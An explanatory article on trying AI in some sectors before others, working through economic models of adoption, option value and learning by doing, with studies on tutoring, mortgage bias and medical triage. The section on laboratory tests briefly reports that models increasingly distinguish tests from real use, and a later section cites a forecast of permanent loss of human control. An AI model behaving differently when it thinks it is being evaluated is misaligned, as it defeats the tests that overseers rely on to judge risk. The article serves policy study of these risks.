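# Trying a new technology in some sectors before others: experimentation and the adoption of AI

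## What does it mean to try a technology in some sectors before others?

Some technologies, such as large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can enter almost every part of an economy at about the same time. The same model can help a pupil with mathematics homework, recommend whether a bank should grant a mortgage, and advise a person with worsening asthma how soon to see a doctor. A society that does not yet know which of these uses are safe can allow one first, watch what happens, and then decide about the others.

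The failures would differ from one use to the next. In homework, the harm shows late, so a tool can look successful if it is judged only on practice sessions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students who had unrestricted access to the model GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without the model.

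In lending, no single applicant can see the harm. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications from real US records. The applications in each pair differed only in the neighbourhood, which had many minority residents in one and was mostly white in the other. Three of the four small, freely downloadable models they tried denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the worst case, one model denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the matched applications from mostly white ones. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions but still tended to attach more reasons for denial to the minority-neighbourhood version, which leaves the applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

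Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, leaves little time to notice a mistake. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

So the choice of which sectors go first also determines what a society can learn. A society could use AI for homework help for a year and see no sign of the neighbourhood bias in lending.

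### Where the question comes from

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman raise this question at the end of a theoretical paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. Society learns about the danger over time, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But the assumption also means that a pilot in three sectors would reveal exactly as much about the danger as no adoption at all.

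They relax the assumption in their concluding remarks. Early adoption, they write, may increase the risks, or it may help people learn about misuse in general or about safe use in a particular sector. These possibilities may justify "experimentation", meaning adopting the technology in a few sectors or trying different uses in some areas. They leave the subject to future work. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, an article on the 2023 working-paper version, the two economists already wanted researchers to examine how a society could experiment in certain sectors without increasing overall risk.

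Later economists call it *learning by waiting* when people learn as time passes, however much they use the technology, and *learning by doing* when they learn only through use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) classify Acemoglu and Lensman's model as learning by waiting only, list several papers that study learning by doing, and combine the two in their own model.

When a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they know more, institutions and habits have grown up around it and it is hard to control. In *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022) trace this problem to David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Experimentation is an attempt to learn about some of those effects earlier, while the technology is still easy to control.

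### Adoption, pilots and harm to others

*Adoption* means that a new technology replaces an old way of working in a firm, a sector or a whole economy. For example, a school has adopted a chatbot when it uses it to set all its exercises, but not when a teacher tries it once. A *sector* is a field of use, such as schools, banking or road transport, with its own users, harms and regulator.

A *pilot programme* is real use of a technology, limited in place, time or number of people, to help decide whether to use it more widely. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this at Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn of likely errors. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen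 half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, while the others worked as before. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which matters when interpreting the results. The study illustrates the form well because it had real patients, a fixed period and a comparison group.

*External harm* falls on people other than those who decide to use the technology. For example, a bank's biased lending model harms applicants. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The same injury can be external or not, depending on who decides. If a student relies on a chatbot and then fails an exam, the harm is external if her school built the chatbot into its lessons, but not if she chose to use it herself.

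*Irreversibility* is the inability to go back to the old technology once people discover that the new one does harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to roll back language models even after it becomes clear that they damage learning. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and the design of a pilot affects it. In Nairobi, 49 clinicians went on practising without the tool, so the old way of working never disappeared. A network that had switched everyone on the same day would have had less of its old practice to return to.

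### Tests, pauses, bans and markets

Deliberate experimentation is most easily confused with laboratory testing. A laboratory test exposes nobody to the consequences of a mistake, which is a good reason to do it first, but the conditions of the test shape the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

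Triage research shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the test format. The Mount Sinai study reported that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced that figure to four written cases with 16 variants each, and tested six other models on the basic version of each case. With the original exam-style question, the models underrated 17% of emergencies. When the same cases were written in a patient's ordinary language and the models answered in prose, they underrated 50%, in every instance by advising the patient to see a doctor the same day. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, the exam format produced more errors than prose did. Three models that chose the emergency option from a lettered list at most a quarter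 of the time recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words. Neither result shows how many real patients would stay at home too long.

Live use reveals faults that such tests miss. Penda's staff had tested AI Consult extensively before the rollout, but they noticed only when they sat with clinicians at work that its advice was no longer arriving in near-real time, because many clinicians were now sending requests at once. They rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

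A general pause applies to everyone in every sector. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The economist Joshua Gans objected that a pause delays the benefits along with the harms. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposed small-scale experiments instead, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. The two proposals are not direct substitutes, because the letter concerned the *training* of stronger systems, while a pilot in a few clinics concerns the *use* of an existing one. A well-run trial of a current system does little to reassure someone who fears what the next model will be able to do.

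Permanent bans suit harms that people already understand. Gans's examples are leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, both of which governments eventually banned. A society that experiments with a new technology keeps it out of riskier sectors only temporarily. Acemoglu and Lensman's version of this policy bars the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", a term that elsewhere usually means a supervised scheme in which chosen firms test products under special rules.

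Finally, markets produce uneven adoption without anyone planning it. In early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of US businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 19.8% nationally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Firms decide for themselves when to start, none of them has to keep a comparison group, and no later decision depends on what they find, so this pattern only resembles trying the technology in some sectors before others. The order can also be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the sectors with the greatest harm to society are those with the least harm to the adopting firms, the market order is the exact reverse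 of the best one. Finance, where biased mortgage decisions would cause harm, is already among the sectors using AI most.

One could argue that introducing a new technology is always an experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) proposed treating it as a social experiment because there are too many unknowns to predict the effects. On that view, the adoption of AI across the American economy is already a very large experiment, and it is poorly recorded.

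### General knowledge and safe use in one sector

People can gain two kinds of knowledge from a trial. One is *general knowledge* of how the technology fails, which is relevant wherever it is used. The other is knowledge of *safe use* in the sector where the trial took place.

Most of what Penda learned was about how to use the model safely in a Nairobi clinic, and almost none of that would help a bank. The team first considered having the model check a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so the team moved the check to the moment a clinician finished filling in a field of the record. They set the tool to raise its most serious alert whenever vital signs were missing, but chose a looser rule for gaps in the patient's history because a stricter one would have changed local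 practice too much. They also coached clinicians who wrote up their notes only after the patient had gone for medicines.

Education is a similar case. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested them without AI, both immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised test scores. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. A school could base a rule on that finding, but it wouldn't help a mortgage lender write one.

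Some lessons from one sector also apply in others. During the first month in Nairobi, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those who never saw the warnings, even though Penda's reviewers judged the alerts to be of generally high quality. Any sector that plans to keep a human in charge of an AI's advice can learn from this that a correct warning may change nothing. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the stated reasons for decisions can be biased even when the decisions look even-handed may also apply elsewhere, since employers and universities also give reasons when they turn people down.

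Which kind of knowledge a society gains affects what it does next. General knowledge changes the estimate of danger in every sector, including those still closed to the technology. Learning how to use the technology safely in one sector reduces the harm there but may not change the estimate for the others.

### No news is good news

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much a trial that finds no harm should change someone's mind. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*.

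Suppose the prior is 20%: one chance in five that the technology is harmful. Suppose also that a harmful technology would reveal itself in the trial half the time, and that a harmless one never raises a false alarm. Now picture 100 technologies that all look like this one. Twenty are harmful, and the trial exposes ten of them. Ninety come through clean, of which ten are harmful, so after a clean trial the probability of harm is 10 in 90, or about 11%. In general, with prior $p$ and a chance $d$ that the trial exposes a harmful technology,

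$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean trial}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Acemoglu and Lensman summarize this principle as "no news is good news". The formula can also be used to calculate how good the news is, which depends almost entirely on $d$. Penda's study included 20,589 visits with the tool, and the clinics' safety reports contained no case in which its advice actively caused harm. If a harmful tool injured one patient in 10,000, the probability of at least one injury in a trial of that size would be about 87%, and a clean record would lower the probability that the tool is harmful from 20% to 3%. If it injured one in 100,000, the probability of at least one injury would be only 19%, and a clean record would lower the probability that the tool is harmful from 20% to only 17%. Both calculations assume that staff notice every injury, which is optimistic.

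People also can't expect in advance that a trial will lower the probability of harm on average. In the example where the trial has an even chance of exposing harm if the technology is harmful, it exposes harm one time in ten, and the probability rises from 20% to 100%. The other nine times, the probability falls to 11%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is still 20%. A trial is worth running because people can stop if it exposes harm and continue if it doesn't, which requires that stopping still be possible.

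Acemoglu and Lensman start from the same 20% in their numerical example, but their evidence is the time that passes without a disaster. They assume that a disaster, if one is going to happen, takes 20 years to arrive on average. At that rate, the 20% falls to 11% after about 14 years without one.

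## Why might a society gain by waiting in the riskier sectors?

Waiting 14 years for the probability of a disaster to fall from 20% to 11% deprives people of large benefits from the technology. Economists worked out in the 1970s when such a wait is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop a piece of land when the development can't be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. In both cases, a planner who expects to know more later but treats today's best guess as certain will make too many irreversible choices.

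### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a sector can adopt a new technology this year or next. Adopting now brings a gain of 10 this year. There is an 80% chance that the technology is safe, in which case it will bring a gain of 30 next year. If it is harmful, it will bring a loss of 100 next year. A sector that has adopted cannot go back. By next year, everyone will know whether the technology is safe.

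$$\text{Adopt now: } 10 + 0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 100 = 14$$

$$\text{Wait a year: } 0.8 \times 30 = 24$$

Waiting is better than adopting now, even though adopting now has a positive expected return and would pass a conventional cost-benefit test. The sector gives up this year's 10 by waiting but avoids an expected loss of 20, because it will adopt only if the news is good. That 20 is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

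The result holds only if adoption is irreversible and people learn about the technology during the year. If the sector could go back, its best plan would be to adopt now and drop the technology next year if it proved harmful, and that plan is worth 34. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would give up this year's gain and leave the gamble unchanged. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance.

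A positive option value does not always mean that waiting is right. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct an economist who had confused the two. If this year's gain in the example were 25, adopting now would be worth 29, more than waiting, although the option value would still be 20.

None of this depends on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the same quantity appears in the theory of business investment, where a firm can build a factory now or first see whether the price of its product rises. He also concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain values with expected ones. It is less clear how much that matters in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more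 conservation, but had a much smaller effect than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

### Many sectors and one possible disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to an economy with very many sectors. The quality of the old technology, $Q_O$, grows at the rate $g_O$, and the quality of the new one, $Q_N$, grows at the faster rate $g_N$. A sector produces $Q_O$ a year with the old technology and $\alpha Q_N$ a year with the new one, where $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits the work.

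In this model, a disaster means that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. The planner assigns probability $\mu$ to a disaster ever happening. If one is going to happen, it arrives at rate $\lambda$, or after $1/\lambda$ years on average. From then on, each sector $i$ that still uses the new technology suffers damage of $\delta_i Q_N$ every year. This damage differs between sectors and can represent disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks.

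When the disaster arrives, each sector using the new technology has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back to the old one. The other users switch back at once, and sectors that never adopted lose nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman first assume that the damage in every sector is at least as large as the new technology's output there, so no planner would choose to keep using it after a disaster. They also show that the results stay the same if each sector faces a separate disaster, as long as beliefs about each disaster follow the same rule.

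The planner decides for every sector at every moment, and maximizes the total of output minus damage over all future years, discounted at a rate $\rho$. Private firms would count only part of the damage and would adopt sooner.

### The condition for adopting

The planner should use the new technology in sector $i$ when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i - \alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

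The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year. A sector that waits gives up only that output, because it can still adopt next year.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. The product $\mu\lambda$ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, given what the planner now believes, and multiplying it by $\eta$ gives the chance per year that the sector gets stuck. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck. The first part is the output of the old technology, which the sector can no longer return to, and the second is the damage minus what the new technology still produces. Both grow each year and continue forever, so dividing them by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives their present value.

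The same condition gives a *damage threshold*, $L$. This is the level of damage at which the planner would be indifferent, and it satisfies

$$\frac{L - \alpha}{\rho - g_N} = \frac{\alpha - e^{-q}}{\mu\lambda\eta} - \frac{e^{-q}}{\rho - g_O},$$

where $q$ is the logarithm of $Q_N/Q_O$, so that $e^{-q}$ is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. On the left, $L - \alpha$ is the net damage per year in a sector right at the threshold, and the division again turns it into a present value. The first term on the right is this year's gain from adopting, divided by the chance of getting stuck. It grows as the new technology pulls ahead and as the fear of disaster fades. The last term is the present value of the old technology's output, which a stuck sector would lose.

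A sector should adopt when its damage $\delta_i$ is below $L$. Since $L$ rises as long as no disaster occurs, sectors adopt in order of their potential for harm, from least to most.

### A wait of about forty years

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, with both starting at the same quality in year 0. The discount rate is 4%, and $\alpha$ is 1. Damages are spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times the sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The disaster again has a probability of 20% and an average arrival time of 20 years.

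In year 0 the new technology offers no extra output, so the first term on the right is zero and $L = 1 - 0.014 \times 50 = 0.30$. The mildest sector has a damage of 1, so no sector adopts.

By year 20 the old technology has fallen to 88.7% of the new one's quality, so switching gains 0.113 of the new technology's output. The probability of a disaster has fallen to 8.4%, and the chance of getting stuck in any one year is $0.084 \times 0.05 \times 0.5$, or about 0.0021. Then

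$$L = 1 + 0.014\left(\frac{0.113}{0.0021} - \frac{0.887}{0.02}\right) \approx 1.13.$$

Damages range from 1 to 5, so the share of sectors below the threshold is $0.13/4$, or about 3%. The table shows the rest of the calculation, along with the case in which the new technology grows at 3.8%.

| Year without a disaster | Probability that one will come | Threshold $L$ at 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting at 2.6% | Sectors adopting at 3.8% |
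|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 2.16 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | above 5 | 100% | 58% |

At 2.6%, the first sector adopts in about year 18 and the last in about year 43. At 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because the threshold depends on one divided by the probability of disaster. The first term on the right doubles when that probability falls from 20% to 10%, and doubles again when it falls from 10% to 5%, a drop only half as large. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption must eventually accelerate if sectors differ in their potential damage. If sectors differ instead in how well the technology suits them, learning tends to make adoption start quickly and slow down later.

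### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the example, a better technology starts to spread sooner. At 3.8% growth, the first sector adopts it in about year 9, half the time it takes at 2.6%. But from about year 22, fewer sectors have adopted at 3.8% growth than would have at 2.6%.

Faster growth raises the loss from being stuck by more than it raises the gain from adoption, because calculating the present value of the loss involves dividing by $\rho - g_N$. Suppose a sector's damage is twice its output, so that being stuck means a net loss of one year's output every year. The present value of that loss is about 71 times current yearly output at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%, because at 3.8% the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. In year 30, a switch gains about two and a half times as much at 3.8% as at 2.6%, but the net damage from being stuck is seven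 times as large.

This effect does not apply to the mildest sectors, where damage exactly equals output. If one of them gets stuck, there is no net damage for growth to multiply, so faster growth only raises the gain, which is why they start earlier.

As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero. The technology's benefits are then so large, and extend so far into the future, that a delay of a few years barely reduces them, while being stuck with the technology after a disaster would be ruinous. The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on a planner who cares almost as much about output centuries from now as about output today.

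This result also depends on damage growing in step with the technology's quality. Acemoglu and Lensman try the alternative in the *Online Appendix* (2024) to their paper, where each sector's damage stays at its initial size however capable the technology becomes. Faster growth then always speeds adoption, since the technology outgrows the harm. Adoption also happens much sooner. Solving the appendix's condition for year 20, at 2.6% growth, gives a threshold of about 4.65, so roughly nine sectors in ten have adopted by then, compared with 3% when damages grow.

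Most of the forty-year wait comes from this one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. Disinformation, for example, does more damage when it is better written. That is plausible for deliberate misuse. It is less plausible for a biased mortgage decision, because the family loses out on the same house however capable the model is.

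Faster growth also speeds adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. If such a sector got stuck with the new technology after a disaster, it would still produce something of value, and more each year. The planner may still delay adoption there for a while, because after a disaster the old technology would be better until the new one became sufficiently more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman stated in the abstract of the 2023 working paper that faster growth slows adoption whenever damages are proportional to the productivity gains. They added in the published abstract that the damages must also be large.

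### How much depends on the guesses

Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values of their parameters are hugely uncertain. They got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They took the growth rates from a 2023 forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth, using the bottom of that range and a point near the middle. They could not have used the top, because a growth rate of 5.6% for the technology would exceed the 4% discount rate and make the value of the future infinite.

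The next table changes one number at a time in the 2.6% case and solves the threshold equation again.

| Change | First sector adopts | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|
| None | year 18 | year 43 |
| New technology starts 20% better than the old | year 3 | year 35 |
| Chance of being stuck is 25% instead of 50% | year 12 | year 34 |
| Initial probability of disaster is 75% instead of 20% | year 44 | year 81 |
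| New technology's growth advantage is 0.055 points instead of 0.6 | year 49 | year 74 |

The first change matters because much of the early wait comes from having nothing to gain by switching, rather than from danger. When the two technologies are equally good, even a small risk is enough to rule out a switch. A society has less reason to wait in sectors where the new technology is already clearly better.

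The 75% figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It refers to a permanent loss of human control during about 18 months of very rapid progress, which is narrower and much faster than Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster. But it shows how widely serious guesses differ, and the choice between them moves the first adoption by 26 years.

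The last row reflects Acemoglu's own estimate of AI's effect on productivity. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he put the total gain over ten years at no more than about 0.55%, or 0.055 points a year, after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. The comparison is rough, because his estimate covers an economy that has only partly adopted AI, while the model's advantage applies to a sector that has switched completely. In an October 2026 interview, he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he had expected but maintained that adoption in production remained slow. If he was right about the gains, the wait would be long mainly because those gains would be so small.

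A society can influence the chance of being stuck more easily than the other numbers. Keeping paper records and trained staff, and keeping the old software working, would lower it. In the appendix, this chance can also differ between sectors, so each sector has its own threshold. In year 30, a sector with a 25% chance of being stuck could adopt if its damage were below 3.9 times its output, while one with a 50% chance would need damage below 2.2 times its output. The "riskier" sectors therefore include those where mistakes are hard to undo, as well as those where mistakes do the most damage.

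### The planner's attitude to risk and knowledge of harm

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral, which means that a certain loss of 20 is exactly as bad as a one-in-five chance of losing 100. Most people would find the gamble worse. A planner who shared their dislike of risk would probably wait longer if the disaster would be very large, but not necessarily otherwise. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back from irreversible decisions applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less consumption at one time in exchange for more at another. For them, the output lost while waiting may outweigh the benefit of waiting.

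The planner also knows the potential damage in every sector, and is unsure only whether the disaster will come. This is a strong assumption, because the adoption rule requires ranking sectors by harm, and people lack such a ranking when a technology is new. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that it is reasonable to assume some knowledge, since the European Union's proposed AI Act already sorted uses into higher and lower risk. They add that if a sector's damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the wait, even if the expected damage is small. Such a sector may therefore be among the last to adopt.

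The model also leaves out other countries. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, pointed out in July 2023 that rival nations with less reliable safety procedures strengthen the case for moving faster. This objection is strongest for the development of the most powerful systems. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which makes a wait of decades impossible for these systems. The objection is much weaker for a decision to keep chatbots out of triage, since a hospital gains little from being ahead of hospitals abroad.

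But the model leaves out one good reason to wait, which is that people can use the time to make the technology safer. In the model, the technology is either dangerous or not from the beginning, and people only learn which over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension of their own model in which a harmful technology can become beneficial, but does so more slowly the more widely people use it. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the risk of every later system. One policy Gan simulates delays development and puts the spare computing power into this research. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This result requires safety research to be productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured whether it is.

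### An order of adoption, not yet an experiment

The most important assumption is that learning does not depend on use. In the 2.6% example, the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% during the 18 years before any sector adopts the technology. Gans (2024) calls learning without use "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and reaches different conclusions when learning requires use.

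Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about land. Fisher and Hanemann defended it by distinguishing two situations. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, so it learns by starting the development. But a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They thought the second situation was often more relevant to environmental harm, but that deciding which one applied required evidence in each case.

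A society can keep a sector closed to AI and still learn about some harms, such as lending bias. Agarwal and colleagues found such bias without refusing any real borrowers. Other problems appear only in live use, which is how Penda's staff discovered that their tool was too slow.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore justify an order of adoption, in which the mildest sectors go first because their own gains exceed their own expected losses. This is different from running an experiment to inform later decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how a single firm should adopt AI, distinguishes waiting, which keeps the firm's options open, from running a pilot, which costs something now and is worth that cost only because it improves a later decision.

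The threshold equation also shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Suppose the probability of disaster stays at 20% until somebody uses the technology. Under the same rule, no sector would adopt it until about year 37, when it would be 25% better than the old technology. A planner who understood this would have a reason to let a sector adopt earlier, even at an expected loss, because nobody would learn more about the risk until the technology was in use.

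## What changes if harms appear only when the technology is used?

If nobody can learn about a danger until the technology is in use, waiting a year forgoes that year's benefits and teaches nobody anything about the danger. Environmental economists discussed this possibility in the 1980s. In a 1993 review, Graham-Tomasi credits the point to Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Learning through use undermines the usual argument for leaving land undeveloped. Fisher and Hanemann, who had defended that argument, conceded that it "surely requires no algebra" to see that this strengthens the case for some development.

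Working out how much stronger takes algebra. Gans does this for AI in a two-period model published in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

### A model with two periods

A planner chooses the share of the economy that uses AI, $x_1$ in the first period and $x_2$ in the second. The share can stand for the number of users or the range of uses, so adopting AI in a few sectors means a low $x_1$. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ in each period. If AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage $d$ in each period. Since $d$ is larger than $b$, a planner who knew AI was harmful would not use it. The prior probability that AI is harmful is $\mu$, and a gain in the second period is worth $\delta$ times the same gain in the first.

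If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this by the end of the first period with probability $x_1$, the share of the economy that has adopted it. The planner learns nothing without adoption, always discovers the harm under full adoption, and discovers it one time in three if a third of the economy adopts. If no bad news arrives, the probability of harm falls according to the earlier formula for a clean trial, with $x_1$ as the chance of exposure.

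Suppose $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt the technology if the expected damage, $4\mu$, were less than the benefit of 1, which means a probability of harm $\mu$ below 25%. Gans calls a planner optimistic if their estimate of $\mu$ is below this threshold and pessimistic if it is above.

### If adoption can be reversed

Suppose the planner adopts AI everywhere in the first period. By the second period the planner knows the truth, and keeps AI only if it is safe. The expected payoff over both periods is

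$$(b - \mu d) + \delta(1-\mu)b,$$

which is positive if

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b} = \frac{1.9}{4.9} \approx 38.8\%.$$

With a 30% prior, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ in the second, for a total of 0.43. The planner accepts the first-period loss because using the technology yields information worth about three times as much. Without the chance to learn, the same planner would never adopt the technology.

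A small trial does worse in this model. If the planner adopts AI in 10% of the economy, the expected loss is only 0.02, but a clean first period lowers the probability of harm from 30% to just 27.8%. That is still above the 25% threshold for expansion, so the planner would not expand whatever the result. The share has to exceed 22% before a clean result could change the decision, and about 30% before the trial's expected benefit exceeds its expected loss. Above that, the expected net benefit rises linearly up to full adoption.

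### If adoption cannot be reversed

Now suppose the planner can expand adoption in the second period but cannot reduce it. If harm comes to light, the planner stops expanding, but the share $x_1$ continues to do a net damage of $d - b$. If no harm comes to light, everyone else adopts too. The expected payoff is

$$(x_1 + \delta)(b - \mu d) + \delta\mu(d-b)\,x_1(1-x_1).$$

The first term is what the planner would get by adopting the share $x_1$ now and everything else next period, regardless of what it learns in between. The second is the value of being able to stop. With probability $\mu x_1$, AI is harmful and the planner finds out in time to spare the remaining $1 - x_1$ of the economy. The second term is zero if nobody adopts in the first period, because the planner learns nothing, or if everybody does, because it learns too late to spare anyone. It is largest when half the economy adopts.

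The best first-period share is therefore

$$x_1^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The planner must also check that the payoff is positive, since never adopting is worth zero.

| Prior probability of harm | No learning possible | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
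| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period, for $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$.*

At a 20% prior probability that AI is harmful, the planner keeps it out of almost a third of the economy in case it proves to be. At 27%, the planner adopts AI in 45% of the economy despite expecting a loss in the first period. The best share falls gradually to about 41% as the prior rises to 28.6%, then drops straight to zero. Above 28.6%, a large trial would leave too many people stuck with a harmful technology, and the planner would learn too little from a smaller one.

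At a 30% prior, the ability to reverse adoption is worth the whole 0.43, or nearly half of a period's full benefits. In his 2024 essay, Gans suggested changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI adoption more reversible, and the model gives a rough idea of how much that could be worth. Partial reversibility also helps. If each adopter had an even chance of being able to go back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the best first-period share at a 30% prior would be about 75%, but the expected payoff would be only 0.05.

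The planner could also spend money to limit the damage, for example on retraining or better cybersecurity. When a mistake does less damage, discovering it early is less valuable. Gans therefore finds that, under learning by doing, such spending partly substitutes for speeding up adoption in order to learn. In the example, if the damage fell from 4 to 3, a planner with a 30% prior would adopt even with no prospect of learning.

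### Learning in the laboratory

Gans then assumes, in his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, that the chance of discovering harm is a constant, $\lambda$, regardless of adoption. He compares the two kinds of learning in four cases, using a planner who cannot learn as the benchmark in each.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
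| **Learning in the laboratory** | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Faster" means the prospect of learning raises the return to slightly wider adoption in the first period. The prospect of learning does not always change the decision, because an optimistic planner who can reverse adoption would adopt everywhere anyway.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom right cell. There, a planner with a 20% prior should adopt nothing in the first period if laboratory tests would detect a harmful technology more than 37% of the time. If the tests would detect it less often, the planner should adopt everywhere at once, because the planner would learn too little by waiting to make up for the lost benefits.

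The equations can also be used to calculate how good a laboratory must be to replace real use. Suppose a planner with a 27% prior can either choose the best level of adoption or leave AI unused for one period while a laboratory studies it, where the only drawback is the delay. If adoption is irreversible, the laboratory does better if it catches more than about 20% of harmful technologies. The best level of adoption would catch 45% of them but leave 45% of the economy stuck with each one. If adoption is reversible, the laboratory would have to catch about 89% to do better. A mediocre laboratory can therefore justify waiting when adoption is hard to undo.

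### What laboratories miss

Gans thinks laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory when the process being studied works the same way there. Regulators already screen drugs, medical treatments and building methods before people use them widely, and he expects such screening to work for AI in similar products. He is more doubtful where harm depends on how people respond to the technology. People respond differently, and a laboratory test can measure the direct effect of a tool but not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it.

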